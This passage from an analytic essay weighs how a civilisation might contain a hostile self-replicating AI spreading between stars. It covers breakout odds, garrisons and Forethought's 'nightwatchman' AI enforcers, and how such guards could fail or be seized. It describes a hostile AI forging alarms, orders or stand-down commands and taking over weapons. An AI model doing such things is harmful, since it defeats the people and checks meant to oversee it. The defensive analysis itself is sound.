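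The defenders might hope to deter the AI instead of defeating it, but writers on interstellar war disagree about whether deterrence works. Korhonen, in *MAD with aliens?*, uses Cold War history to argue that at least some fears of alien attack are exaggerated. The magazine Nautilus adds that neighbouring civilisations might see an act of aggression and join the battle. Gwern, in *Colder Wars*, argues that the threat of mutual destruction will not work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

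The physics supports Gwern when both Dyson swarms are exposed, since the side that fires first could melt the other's collectors without warning. Millidge proposes keeping spare factories cold and hidden on obscure orbits so that the victim could rebuild and strike back. This might deter an opponent that valued its own swarm, but an AI with seeds at a thousand other stars would lose little if the defenders destroyed one system in return.

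### Machines that change sides

All these calculations assume that each side keeps control of its own weapons. Millidge acknowledges leaving out espionage, attacks on computers and what he calls memetic warfare, meaning ideas that spread through a population and change its loyalties. He expects mature AI civilisations to be safe from attacks on their computers because the mathematics of encryption strongly favours the defender. But encryption protects a system only if the surrounding software has no exploitable faults and nobody who holds the keys can be fooled or bribed. On memetic warfare, he assumes that each civilisation is unified and constantly corrects errors in its own thinking. JordanStone is less confident and names contagious ideas as one of the four galactic dangers they worry about most.

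These simplifications would be reasonable for most enemies, but they leave out what a hostile AI might be unusually good at. A garrison has to listen for alarms, accept orders from distant commanders and sometimes install new designs, and the AI could try to forge the alarms, orders or designs. If it took control of a garrison's lasers, it would no longer need to grow from a 30-gram seed, because it would start with the star's entire energy output and a list of the neighbours' positions.

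## What would containment need to have in place beforehand?

Garrisons, sensors and secure lines of command can stop a breakout only if they exist before it happens. Building them across a galaxy would be enormously expensive, so it matters how likely a breakout is. One argument holds that it is bound to come eventually. Suppose there are *n* settled star systems, and each has an independent chance *p* of releasing a hostile AI in any century. The chance of at least one release per century is then

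$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With 10¹¹ systems and a chance *p* of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), this comes to about 10% per century and 63% over ten centuries. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Chance per system per century | Average time between breakouts in the Galaxy | Chance of at least one in ten centuries |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 1 year | Practically certain |
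| One in a trillion | 1,000 years | 63% |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 1 million years | 0.1% |
| One in 10¹⁸ | 1 billion years | One in a million |

JordanStone's prediction of near-certain disaster depends on this argument and on the assumption that no superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) came with the settlers to prevent it.

In a comment under the post, Ord gives his own version, based on exposure to risk. A galaxy with 100 billion settled systems faces 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. He thinks one civilisation might get its risk down to 1% per century without great difficulty. To keep the whole Galaxy at 1%, each system would have to reach one in 10 trillion per century, and he is less sure that this is possible. Ord suspects that the number of separately governed systems matters more than the number of people, because there may be nobody who can restrain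 the most reckless system in the way that a well-run system can restrain its most reckless citizen.

### Is a breakout really bound to happen?

The formula assumes that *p* never changes. If it doesn't, any value above zero makes a breakout certain in the end. But suppose *p* starts at one in a trillion and halves every century. The expected number of breakouts over all future time is then

$$0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + \dots = 0.2,$$

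and the chance that there is ever one is only 18%. If *p* falls by 10% per century, the sum is 1 and the chance is 63%. Ord says much the same about survival in general, which can last indefinitely only if a civilisation keeps cutting its risk by a constant fraction each century. A galaxy that became safer for a thousand years and then stopped improving would still have a breakout sooner or later.

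Breakouts in different systems may not be independent either. Suppose every colony uses the same design of AI, with a 90% chance that the design is perfectly safe and a 10% chance that it has a flaw. If the flaw gives each system a one in 100 billion chance of a breakout per century, the average over both cases is still one in a trillion, but the chance of at least one breakout in ten centuries falls from 63% to 10%. However, a flawed design would cause about ten breakouts in that time, and the defenders would have to fight several swarms at once.

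Shared values could have a similar effect. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), which the same author wrote under the name Stone, gives moral convergence as perhaps one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If there are moral truths that every advanced civilisation discovers, or if similar pressures and similar AI systems push them all towards similar values, few would do anything that might destroy everyone, even if they agreed about nothing else. This is a good reason to expect fewer deliberate releases, but it does little to prevent accidents. As Ord points out, part of the accident risk grows with the number of systems even if all of them are well-intentioned and coordinated. Each colony that builds a new superintelligence adds another chance of an accident.

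Lukas Finnveden doubts the conclusion partly because he expects people to solve the problem in advance. Travel between the stars is so slow and difficult, he argues, that very capable AIs will probably exist first and have plenty of time to work on it. This assumes that people learn to make those AIs trustworthy. JordanStone partly agrees, but worries that AI might speed up technology more than wisdom and that ships might leave in haste.

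Finnveden's other reason is that he thinks a prepared civilisation could destroy a swarm early. The formula gives the chance of a breakout, which is a galactic disaster only if nobody stops it. If containment worked 99 times in 100, the chance of an unstopped breakout would fall from 10% to 0.1% per century, and from 63% to 1% over ten centuries. The cumulative argument is therefore a good reason to prepare rather than to assume that preparing is hopeless.

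### Six requirements

JordanStone lists six requirements for a system of government that could prevent every galactic disaster, including astronomical suffering. The right-hand column below applies them to a hostile AI.

| Requirement | What it would take against a hostile AI |
|---|---|
| Spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them | A guard at each star before anyone can build there |
| Be impossible to overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid | Resistance to an AI that forges orders and takes over weapons |
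| Know every possible route to disaster | Knowledge of how such an AI might arise and how small its seeds could be |
| Be able to observe any activity on those routes | A view inside computers as well as factories |
| Have the power to stop anyone | More force than the colony and any AI it builds |
| Find new alien civilisations and include them or cooperate with them | A way to deal with swarms that nobody here released |

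JordanStone says the requirements for knowledge, observation and power basically describe God, and suggests that people might have to build something like a god, or at least a superintelligence, before they settle other stars.

The requirements are somewhat less extreme for a hostile AI alone, because a swarm needs materials, energy and a way to leave, while vacuum decay might depend on physics that nobody has discovered. Observation is probably the hardest part, since someone could create a hostile AI entirely by computation, and a computer running one gives off the same heat as a computer doing something useful. But the AI can't reach another star without sending something there, so a guard that misses its creation still has a chance to catch the launch.

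### Fleets, limits and agreements

The possible designs differ mainly in which systems they cover and how long force takes to arrive. The delays below assume that alarms travel at the speed of light and ships at 0.5c.

| Design | Systems covered | Delay before force arrives | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central fleet | All, in principle | 75,000 years at 25,000 ly | The swarm keeps growing throughout |
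| Garrison in every settled system | Settled ones | Hours | No control over what the colony itself builds or launches |
| Cap on resources, with a stronger enforcer | Those near the enforcer's bases | About a century at 35 ly | Light probes need few resources |
| Agreement among neighbours | Those with enough willing neighbours | About 54 years at 18 ly | Neighbours that refuse or secretly join forces |
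| Alarms built into every colony | Settled ones | Decades | No force on the spot |
| No settlement beyond the Solar System | The Solar System | Hours | No outposts to meet a swarm from elsewhere |
| Nightwatchman on every colony ship | Those settled by such ships | Hours, or before launch | Ships that left earlier, and aliens |

A central fleet is the weakest design because of the distances. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have historically held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia. In that time, light travels about a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star.

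A garrison can act within hours, and putting one in every system would space them more closely than was needed to intercept a swarm from ahead. But a garrison watches for arrivals from outside the system. If the local colony builds the hostile AI, the garrison is useful only if it also has the authority to inspect and overrule the colony.

Stone proposes capping the resources each civilisation may own, so that none has enough to set off a galactic disaster, whether the limit turns out to be one star system or a million. Only the enforcer could legally hold more, which would let it overpower anyone who broke the rule. Stone admits that the plan assumes self-replicating spacecraft are not a threat, so it can't be a complete defence against a hostile AI. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching one probe with a 30-gram replicator at 0.1c takes less energy than humanity now uses in half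 a minute, so any cap that let a colony live well would also let it launch such a probe.

A cap would still help when hostile industry is hard to tell from harmless industry. A Dyson swarm's heat shows roughly how much power its builder controls, so the enforcer could act against any system above the limit without judging the builder's motives.

Stone also asks how the enforcer could spread out enough to respond quickly and still be strong enough to win. In the earlier illustration, overpowering one prepared system takes the power of 100. About 700 systems lie within 35 ly of any star in the Sun's neighbourhood, so the enforcer would have to own one star in seven to have that much power within 35 ly of every system.

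Without an enforcer, neighbours could agree to act together against anyone who exceeded the limit. Stone thinks this would be in their interest, since it would also stop any one of them from dominating the rest. But on the same assumption, it would take all of the nearest 100 systems, which extend to about 18 ly. The furthest would arrive about 54 years after the breakout. If the AI began with an industry like humanity's and doubled it every year, it would have enclosed its star ten years before they arrived. A few members might also decide the limit was foolish and pool their resources, and Stone expects this to happen often among billions of civilisations. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) adds that neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the fighting to someone else.

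Stone quotes a milder idea from Jacob Watts, which is to build a monitoring system into every colony. It would delete anything irrelevant and raise the alarm about the rest, but would have little power of its own. This would remove most of the delay in detecting a breakout, but wouldn't get help there any faster.

### Staying at home, or sending only machines

People could avoid the problem by never leaving the Solar System. Stone doesn't consider this a serious option, because it gives up almost everything the Universe has to offer. Ord and Stone both discuss a compromise in which the stars are settled without any independent people there. Machines could harvest energy for later use, or run virtual worlds whose inhabitants couldn't affect anything outside. Ord also mentions low-technology utopias, whose people couldn't build anything dangerous.

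These plans would reduce the number of people able to release a hostile AI. But a galaxy of harvesting machines is also a self-replicating population run by AI. If its software went wrong, nobody would be living in the affected systems to notice, and the machines would already control whole stars. To be safe, these plans would need harvesters about as trustworthy as the guard in any other design.

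Delaying expansion into space would give up less than never expanding, and would give people time to choose rules. Without those rules, a delay would only postpone the first unguarded colony. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recommends deciding in advance how to divide up property, settle disputes and restrict weapons. It also warns that long delays may require more international agreement than is feasible, since companies and governments both have reasons to hurry.

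### An AI on every colony ship

The nightwatchman proposal would put the enforcer on the ship. It grew out of a supplement on space governance to *AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The plan recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay the creation of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The supplement is mainly about who should own the stars. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critique of the plan, the supplement suggests distributing a tenth of the resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. Most stars would then have no owner for a very long time, and somebody would have to keep the early colonies from taking them. The supplement mentions in passing that every colonising probe might carry a superintelligent nightwatchman to prevent this.

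Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, developed the suggestion into a fuller design in August 2026. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and property and enforces contracts. Others had already proposed similar ideas. In 2025, someone called Buck suggested in a comment under JordanStone's post that AI monitors could travel with settlers, and Aviel Parrack described powerful but tightly restricted machine enforcers. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* uses the name for a different proposal, an AI at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China.

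In this design, people agree on a short universal code before any probe leaves the Solar System. The code would forbid taking others' property, destroying the Universe and creating astronomical suffering. Every probe then has to carry an AI that enforces the code. The AI would probably add little weight, because a self-replicating probe needs a capable computer anyway.

When the probe arrives and starts to build, the nightwatchman makes sure it stays more powerful than anything else in the system. It monitors the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences. Any new one must either share the nightwatchman's aims or be unable to interfere with it. The nightwatchman, or a delegate it trusts, also audits how the colony uses computers and other resources. Within these limits, the inhabitants govern themselves.

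No probe may then leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman on board, so the next colony has the same guard from the start and applies the same rule to its own ships. The nightwatchman also blocks launches that break any rules against racing, which would be meant to stop settlers from burning up stars to reach new territory first. It could enforce contracts between distant systems if both sides wanted that, and perhaps collect taxes.

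Control over departures is the most useful part of containment against a hostile AI. Before a swarm leaves its first star, everything the defenders need to stop is in one place, and a guard who is already there loses no time waiting for light from another star. Once the swarm has left, the defenders have to surround it. The rule that a departing ship must carry an approved nightwatchman is also much easier to define than a rule against torture and slavery. A comment on *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that an advanced AI might need to think hard about where exactly to draw the line on those.

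Enforcing the rule would be harder than defining it. Forethought thinks the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility. Even that may not be enough if a replicator can weigh 30 grams, because a small, hidden launcher could send one out. If the launcher were among the comets, a light-year from the star, nobody near the star would see it fire until a year later. The nightwatchman would therefore need stations throughout the system, including in regions where nobody lives.

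Forethought would exempt probes that move very slowly or can't copy themselves, on the grounds that neither kind is a threat. The exemption for slow probes looks risky. A self-replicating probe that leaves at 0.01c reaches a star 10 light-years away in 1,000 years and, unless a nightwatchman gets there first, can then build a launcher for much faster probes.

### Updating the rules

The nightwatchmen would change their policy if legitimate authorities sent them new instructions, for example because everyone had voted for another prohibition or somebody had discovered a new way to destroy the Universe. Forethought doesn't specify who would vote or how. It expects few warnings about new dangers, because science would probably be nearly complete before expansion began.

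A colony 25,000 light-years away would wait at least 25,000 years for an update, so the original rules and defences have to be nearly right from the start. In the very distant future, the expansion of space would cut off the remotest settlements from updates.

A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests testing societies inside the Solar System first, increasing everyone's resources tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong. This would reveal many faults with little effort. But it could not fully test a guard that has to work alone for thousands of years, because help in the Solar System is never more than a few years away.

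Forethought says that the nightwatchmen need 100% reliability, meaning, according to a footnote, that the expected number of failures across the whole future should be far below one. If each star system had one attempted breakout every trillion centuries, there would be about 10 million attempts in the Milky Way alone over 10 billion years. To keep the expected number of escapes to 0.1 or less, the nightwatchmen could fail at most once per 100 million attempts. Backups, error correction and mathematically verified software might achieve this against random faults, but nobody has demonstrated anything close to it against an intelligent opponent.

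The nightwatchmen might eventually be able to switch themselves off. Forethought suggests they do this once people have settled every reachable system, and ideally once the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of one another's reach, so that a disaster in one could not spread to the others. But gravity will keep the stars of each galaxy together, so a swarm could still cross the Milky Way after its nightwatchmen had switched off.

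### Why timing decides the matter

Forethought advises against sending probes first and nightwatchmen later, because a rogue system might outrun or overpower a guard that arrives late. The first nightwatchman has to be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for the Galaxy, and nobody knows how capable such a probe would have to be.

An early, slow mission would not necessarily be out of reach. If it travels to a star at distance *d* at speed *u*, a later ship with speed *w* can arrive first if it leaves within

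$$T = d\left(\frac{1}{u} - \frac{1}{w}\right).$$

A ship travelling to the nearest star at 0.1c can leave up to about 380 years after a mission travelling at 0.01c and still overtake it before it arrives. A ship travelling at 0.5c can leave up to about 34 years after a mission travelling at 0.1c and still overtake it.

JordanStone thinks early settlers would probably be in no hurry to move on to another star, so a faster mission could reach them and invite them to join the common system of government. JordanStone is uneasy about this plan, partly because the settlers' system might be easy to defend. An invitation would work while a colony was small or its people were willing, but it might be useless against an established colony that refused. There may be a fair amount of time to prepare. In 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus for the date of a human interstellar mission was 2248, with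 a 25% chance of one by 2116. Uncrewed self-replicating probes are the greater danger, though, and they could leave sooner.

Defenders might still be able to contain a single unguarded self-replicating probe after it leaves the Sun. Suppose the probe flies to another star and needs τ years there to build a launcher that can reach every other star directly. Its route to any third star then includes a τ-year stop and possibly a detour. If the defenders launch nightwatchmen from the Sun towards all the other stars less than τ years after the probe leaves, and everything travels at the same speed, the nightwatchmen arrive first everywhere except at the star the probe has taken.

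On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for building a Dyson swarm, that would give the defenders 31 years. They would need the launcher almost ready when the probe escaped, because building one from nothing would take all 31 years. They would also have to see the probe leave. Nightwatchmen on the far side of the probe's new star might have only a few years to prepare before the hostile machines arrived. Still, the calculation suggests that a civilisation could delay settlement fairly safely if it first built what it needed to settle quickly. This policy would be hard to maintain, since whoever controlled the finished launcher could use it to start the settlement race themselves.

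The prospect of owning stars could also make people impatient. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* reports the supplement's warning that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the period of rapid AI progress competing for position instead of reducing risk. Handing out the stars in stages might weaken the motive to compete, but only if people who have to wait trust that their share will still be there.

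### AIs that never agreed to the rules

These measures bind only ships that leave under the rules. A superintelligence that turned hostile on Earth before the first nightwatchman existed would not put one on its own probes. Its makers would have failed to build a superintelligence that people can trust, which the proposal also depends on doing. The delay in *AI 2040* is partly meant to address this earlier danger. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's creators think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready.

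An AI of alien origin would not be bound by the rules either. JordanStone takes this seriously enough to conclude in the post, "If aliens exist, there is no long-term future." The nightwatchmen could still help by serving as garrisons at every star they had reached. But they could not inspect the factories where the swarm began or stop its first launch, so the defenders would again have to watch for the swarm's light and fight it with whatever forces lay in its path.

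Stone thinks aliens would make an enforcer much harder to set up, and that agreements with them might fail for lack of shared history or values. Aliens would also strengthen the case for expanding quickly, before others took control of the Galaxy. This conflicts with Forethought's advice to wait until the rules are ready.

Waiting would probably do little harm, however. If two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed *v*, a delay of *T* years by one moves their meeting point by only *vT*/2. At 0.5c, a civilisation that waited 1,000 years would lose 250 ly. If Hanson and colleagues are right about how far off such a meeting is, that loss is trivial. The delay would matter only if a swarm were already close, and then a fleet of unguarded colony ships would be a poor defence.

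## Would the containment force be as dangerous as the AI?

To stop a hostile swarm wherever it appeared, a containment force would need armed machines at every star the swarm could reach. Because messages between stars are slow, these machines would have to decide for themselves when to fight, and to win they would need better weapons than the swarm. If they turned on the people they were protecting, they would already hold every system that a swarm would have to conquer one at a time. That outcome would be at least as bad as the disaster the force was meant to prevent.

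The need for wide coverage and local decisions is hard to dispute, but not every force needs overwhelming weapons. A garrison that regularly inspects its own system might only ever face a few kilograms of newly landed machinery, while a fleet that retakes lost systems might need the combined power of hundreds of stars. Hunters that get their materials from asteroids fit the dilemma best, since only their programming would limit their numbers. The argument also leaves out probability. A force that would be terrible if it failed may still be worth having if it is much less likely to fail than a swarm is to appear.

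### Copying errors

Sagan and Newman feared that a copying error could make a probe run out of control, and the same could happen to the containment force's machines. Tipler answered that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, and could build checks so deeply into the machines that a miscopied one would never start working. Wiley suggests that a checksum, a number calculated from the whole blueprint, might be enough. A new machine would not start if its number differed from the original's.

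Wiley also compares runaway probes with cancer. Filling the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ copies, roughly one for each star. The cells of a human body divide about 10¹⁶ times in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never have a malignant tumour. He concludes that even if the probes' safeguards were no better than the body's, the risk of one runaway probe in the Galaxy would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. In rich countries about four people in ten get cancer in their lifetime, so the risk would be about four in a million.

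This is reasonable for explorers that make one copy per star, but a containment force has to stay and replace its machines as they wear out. If each of 10¹¹ garrisons has 100 machines and replaces each of them every thousand years, the force makes 10¹⁹ copies in a billion years, a thousand times the number of cell divisions in a human body. At the body's rate, about 400 of those copies would start a runaway line. The force therefore needs much better safeguards than biology has. This seems achievable for the blueprint. A 128-bit checksum misses about one random error in 3 × 10³⁸, so it would almost certainly catch every error even if all 10¹⁹ copies were faulty.

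Errors might also break the machines without making them hostile. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that errors build up over generations until the probes stop working, which would explain why nobody has found any. If the defenders' machines failed this way, they would leave stars unguarded but would not become a rogue army. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, judges that the debate between Sagan and Tipler ended without a clear winner. Tipler seems to have had the better argument on copying alone.

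But a checksum shows only that a machine began as an exact copy. Radiation could later alter its program and change its goals, an objection that readers of *Physics Today* raised against Tipler in 1982, according to Science Frontiers. Learning could change its goals too, and a garrison that has to adapt to a clever enemy must be able to learn. Wiley answers that we should dismiss the cancer scenario for probes if we can't imagine it happening to a group of brilliant and wise human explorers. Explorers pass this test easily, but armies do less well because people with unchallenged military power have often abused it.

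### How reliable the garrisons must be

A billion years is 10⁷ centuries. If one rogue garrison is enough to ruin the Galaxy, and the total risk over that time has to stay below 1%, the chance *p* that any one garrison turns hostile in a century must satisfy

$$10^{11} \times 10^{7} \times p < 0.01, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p < 10^{-20}.$$

Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p*, engineers need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. Here that means 3 × 10²⁰ garrison-centuries, or 300 times the force's total service, so the defenders would have to rely on the design instead.

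Garrisons could meet the target on paper if each had three separate controllers and fired only when all three agreed. If each controller has a one in 10 million chance per century of turning hostile, and the three fail independently, the chance that all three turn hostile in the same century is 10⁻²¹. But if 1% of the faults affect all three at once, as a shared software error would, that chance rises to 10⁻⁹, and about a billion garrisons turn hostile over the billion years. Requiring all three to agree also makes a garrison more likely to do nothing during a real attack, because one broken controller can block the other two.

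The target is much less strict if the other garrisons can contain a rogue one. If they succeed 99 times in 100, *p* can be as high as 10⁻¹⁸, though that is still far below anything engineers have demonstrated.

### Identical guards or varied ones

Forethought admits that its nightwatchmen share this weakness. If they were all identical, one bug could affect them all, and by design they would be stronger than anything else in their systems. Several different designs could enforce the same rules, but each extra design raises the chance that at least one is flawed.

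The table assumes that each design guards an equal share of the stars and independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a hidden flaw that turns its guards hostile.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that more than half are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 8.6% | One in 80 million |

If one rogue system could ruin all the others, for example by triggering vacuum decay, only the middle column matters, and a single design is safest. If loyal guards can confine a rogue system, the right-hand column matters more, and nine designs are far safer than one.

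Varied garrison designs look better against a hostile AI that has to spread by ship or attack with beams, as long as defence has some advantage and the designs are well mixed. A rogue garrison near the Sun would have about 16 other stars within 10 light-years, and with nine designs, about 14 of their garrisons would differ from it. Those garrisons might not be strong enough to retake the system, but they would have a good chance of stopping whatever the rogue launched.

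Real designs would be less independent than the table assumes. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. Different versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Nine guards from the same AI company, or from the same superintelligence, might well share a flaw. All nine would also enforce the same rules, so varying the designs would not protect against a mistake in the rules.

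### Seizure and misuse

Stone worries that a galactic enforcer might become corrupt, drift from its original values or cause the catastrophe itself, even with a council overseeing it. Even a perfectly reliable containment force would obey anyone who could send it a valid order. Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk* warns that whether a machine can replicate itself is a poor guide to how easily somebody could hijack it. A containment force that can't copy itself might therefore still be an attractive target.

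If a usurper seized headquarters and sent out an order at the speed of light, a later countermand from the same place could never overtake it. The garrisons could protect themselves by waiting 1,000 years before obeying any order that widens their powers. A countermand sent within 1,000 years of the order would then reach every garrison in time. A usurper who kept control for longer would still win, and genuine updates against a new weapon would take effect 1,000 years late.

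The garrisons also could not safely make an exception for orders that reduce their powers, because a hostile AI would want to forge an order to stand down.

### Permanent rules and lost freedom

Forethought calls its own proposal a lock-in event, a decision that later generations may be unable to reverse. The code could block moral progress if it forbids too much and is hard to change. But somebody will get around it if it forbids too little, or change it for bad reasons if that is easy. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. It defends the nightwatchman as close to the least lock-in that would prevent a catastrophe, and contrasts it with filling the Universe with one kind of happy mind or letting a wise AI make every important decision.

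This defence is reasonable if the alternatives are that drastic. But even a short code needs interpretation. If a rule bars unapproved self-replicating probes from leaving a system, somebody has to decide what counts as a probe and who may approve one. The garrison would have to answer such questions about technologies that the people who wrote the code had never seen.

The containment force would also have to watch people closely. Forethought expects such a "nightwatchman" to look for attempts to build superweapons, launch ships, or weaken its surveillance. Looking for the last of these is the most troubling, because legitimate privacy software and peaceful resistance to surveillance could both be mistaken for such attempts. Forethought suggests matching the surveillance to the danger, so that a few people could evade galactic taxes but nobody could work secretly on destroying the Universe.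 It also mentions "structured transparency", a set of methods for checking one fact about an activity without revealing the rest.

Even so, Forethought concedes that some people would find life under such a guard worse in itself, and Stone sees a deep tension between a galactic enforcer and free will. Forethought replies that most lives may come after the galaxies have drifted apart and the nightwatchmen have switched off, so only a small fraction of all the people who ever live would be under surveillance. That may be true, but it would be little comfort to those people, who might include everyone born in the next 100 billion years.

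### What the neighbours would see

A civilisation outside the force's territory would see armed machines arriving at one star after another, which is also what a swarm looks like. It could ask what they were for, but it might not get an answer in time. If the force sets out from a distance *D* at speed *v*, the warning time is *D*(1/*v* − 1/*c*), as it is for a swarm. A question to its government and the reply take 2*D*/*c*. The number of exchanges that fit in before the ships arrive is therefore

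$$n = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{v} - 1\right),$$

whatever the distance. At 0.1c there is time for four exchanges, and a force that wants to leave time for even one must travel no faster than a third of the speed of light. If the force leaves from 500 ly away at 0.5c, its government's first reply arrives 500 years after its ships do.

The ships could answer sooner, but a hostile AI would give the same reassuring answers. If the neighbours think there is a 10% chance that the force is hostile, and expect to lose a twentieth as much by launching a surprise attack as they would in an invasion, attacking first looks safer. Gwern's prediction of pre-emptive strikes would then come true even though neither side wanted a war. The force could reduce the danger by advancing slowly, stopping at a border well short of its neighbours and letting them inspect its machines. But stopping short would leave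 stars for a swarm to use.

False alarms make the force dangerous to its own side as well. On the earlier figures, only one alarm in 10 million would be genuine, so a force that fired on every alarm without further checks would destroy about 10 million harmless systems for each swarm. A colony attacked by mistake would defend itself, and its resistance might look like proof that it was hostile. A hostile AI could also make harmless systems look suspicious so that the force would destroy them.

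### Asteroids and nanomachines

People have faced smaller versions of this dilemma. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that the ability to push asteroids away from the Earth was more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone who had it could also push one towards the Earth. They put the chance of an impact large enough to disrupt civilisation at one in a few thousand per century. They and two colleagues calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer a known asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued the 2,000 or so asteroids at least a kilometre wide, finding a suitable one might take no more than a few years.

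Sagan and Ostro recommended paying for the survey, at about $300 million, and building weapons only if somebody found an asteroid on a collision course. They did not find "a launch-ready armada" reassuring, and they saw almost nothing to lose by waiting, since the survey would probably give decades of warning.

*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a study by the charity Founders Pledge, argues that they overstated the danger. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) The study traces the idea back to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox. It points out that people protecting the Earth only have to make an asteroid miss, while an attacker has to hit a small target. Defenders with the same technology could push the asteroid off course again, and they would have months or more to do it. Anyone capable of such an attack would have easier ways to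 kill large numbers of people.

This is a good reply about asteroids, but it doesn't apply to a containment force. A laser that can melt a swarm's factory can also melt a colony's, and the colony is easier to find because it isn't hiding.

The advice to wait applies only partly here. Building a Dyson swarm takes 31 years on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, so a system that starts building when it first sees light from a breakout will be ready in time only if it is far enough away. An AI spreading at 0.1c would catch hardly any neighbouring systems unprepared. At 0.5c it would reach all of the roughly 500 stars within 31 ly before they were ready, and at 0.9c it would reach about 360,000. Waiting is therefore sensible if the AI spreads slowly, but would leave very many stars unprepared if it spreads fast. Sensors and factories without weapons might be a workable compromise, since they would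 shorten the delay without putting an army at every star.

Even searching for threats could create pressure to build weapons. Sagan and Ostro expected thousands of near misses before anyone found an asteroid on an imminent collision course, and feared that a worried public would demand weapons against threats that didn't exist. A galactic sensor network with frequent false alarms could have the same effect.

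The engineer Eric Drexler's proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986) is a closer parallel. Drexler feared that microscopic self-replicating machines might consume the living world. He proposed "active shields", defensive machines spread through the environment to destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells destroy bacteria. He hoped that designers could limit the shields to defence.

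*Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* argues that such a shield would eventually have to copy itself too, to keep up with increasingly sophisticated attackers. It also reports the computer scientist Bill Joy's objection that the shield would itself be dangerous, because it might attack the living world it was protecting, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body. The containment force presents the same dilemma on a larger scale, including the problem of false alarms.

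People disagreed about whether a shield would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for warning about AI, called active shields "a pipe dream" against replicators designed for war. Anders Sandberg quoted this in a mailing-list post, *Re: Major Technologies* (1999), and answered that effective attackers and effective immune systems both seemed hard to build, but neither gave a calculation there.

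Writers also disagree about who should hold such weapons. A later chapter, Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, calls for "multipolar" active shields, which no single power would control. Sagan and Ostro thought it wildly unrealistic to hope that many nations with deflection technology would keep one another in check. For a galaxy, the multipolar version seems better, if only because light delays make central control so difficult.

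### Making the force safer

The simplest safeguard is a narrow remit. The garrison may act only against unapproved self-replicating machines, so it may not collect taxes or choose governments. This makes honest mistakes less likely and abuse easier to recognise. But the remit doesn't make the garrison's weapons any less powerful, so it offers no protection once somebody has taken control of them.

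Verified software goes further, because a mathematical proof can show that a program always does what its specification requires. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. A guard able to outwit a superintelligence would be far more complicated. A proof also can't show that the specification is well chosen, that the sensors are accurate or that radiation hasn't damaged the hardware. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody can ensure that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code.

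*To evolve or not to evolve* proposes physical and software limits for self-replicating machines on the Moon. The machines would need scarce metals that their owners controlled, which would act as a kill switch. They could not learn while working or transmit to one another, and error-correcting codes would prevent mutation. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe another limit, the broadcast architecture, in which the machines carry no blueprint and build only from instructions sent by a central transmitter.

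These limits would suit a mining operation, but in a garrison most of them would also help the enemy. A guard that can't learn would lose to a swarm that can, and guards that can't communicate can't warn each other. The swarm could also destroy the transmitter, which would leave the garrison unable to build replacements, or capture it and tell the garrison what to build.

Confining garrisons to their own systems looks more promising, especially if they are close together. If a garrison 10 light-years from the breakout waits at home, a swarm moving at 0.5c will hold about 17 stars when it arrives, instead of seven if the garrison goes out to meet it. But confined garrisons can't retake the stars they lose.

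Confined garrisons could still fire on their neighbours, so the limits have to cover their weapons too. A garrison might be allowed to use only a millionth of its star's output, in lasers with separate mirrors 100 metres wide. At a range equal to the Earth's distance from the Sun, it could aim enough light to melt thin collectors at about 36 million targets at once. At a star 10 ly away, all its lasers together would deliver about 90 watts per square metre, a fifteenth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The garrison could therefore be very strong within its own system while being nearly harmless to its neighbours. If it turned hostile, it could build more lasers or link its mirrors into a larger array, but it would have to double its power 20 times to use the star's whole output, and its neighbours would have a good chance of noticing.

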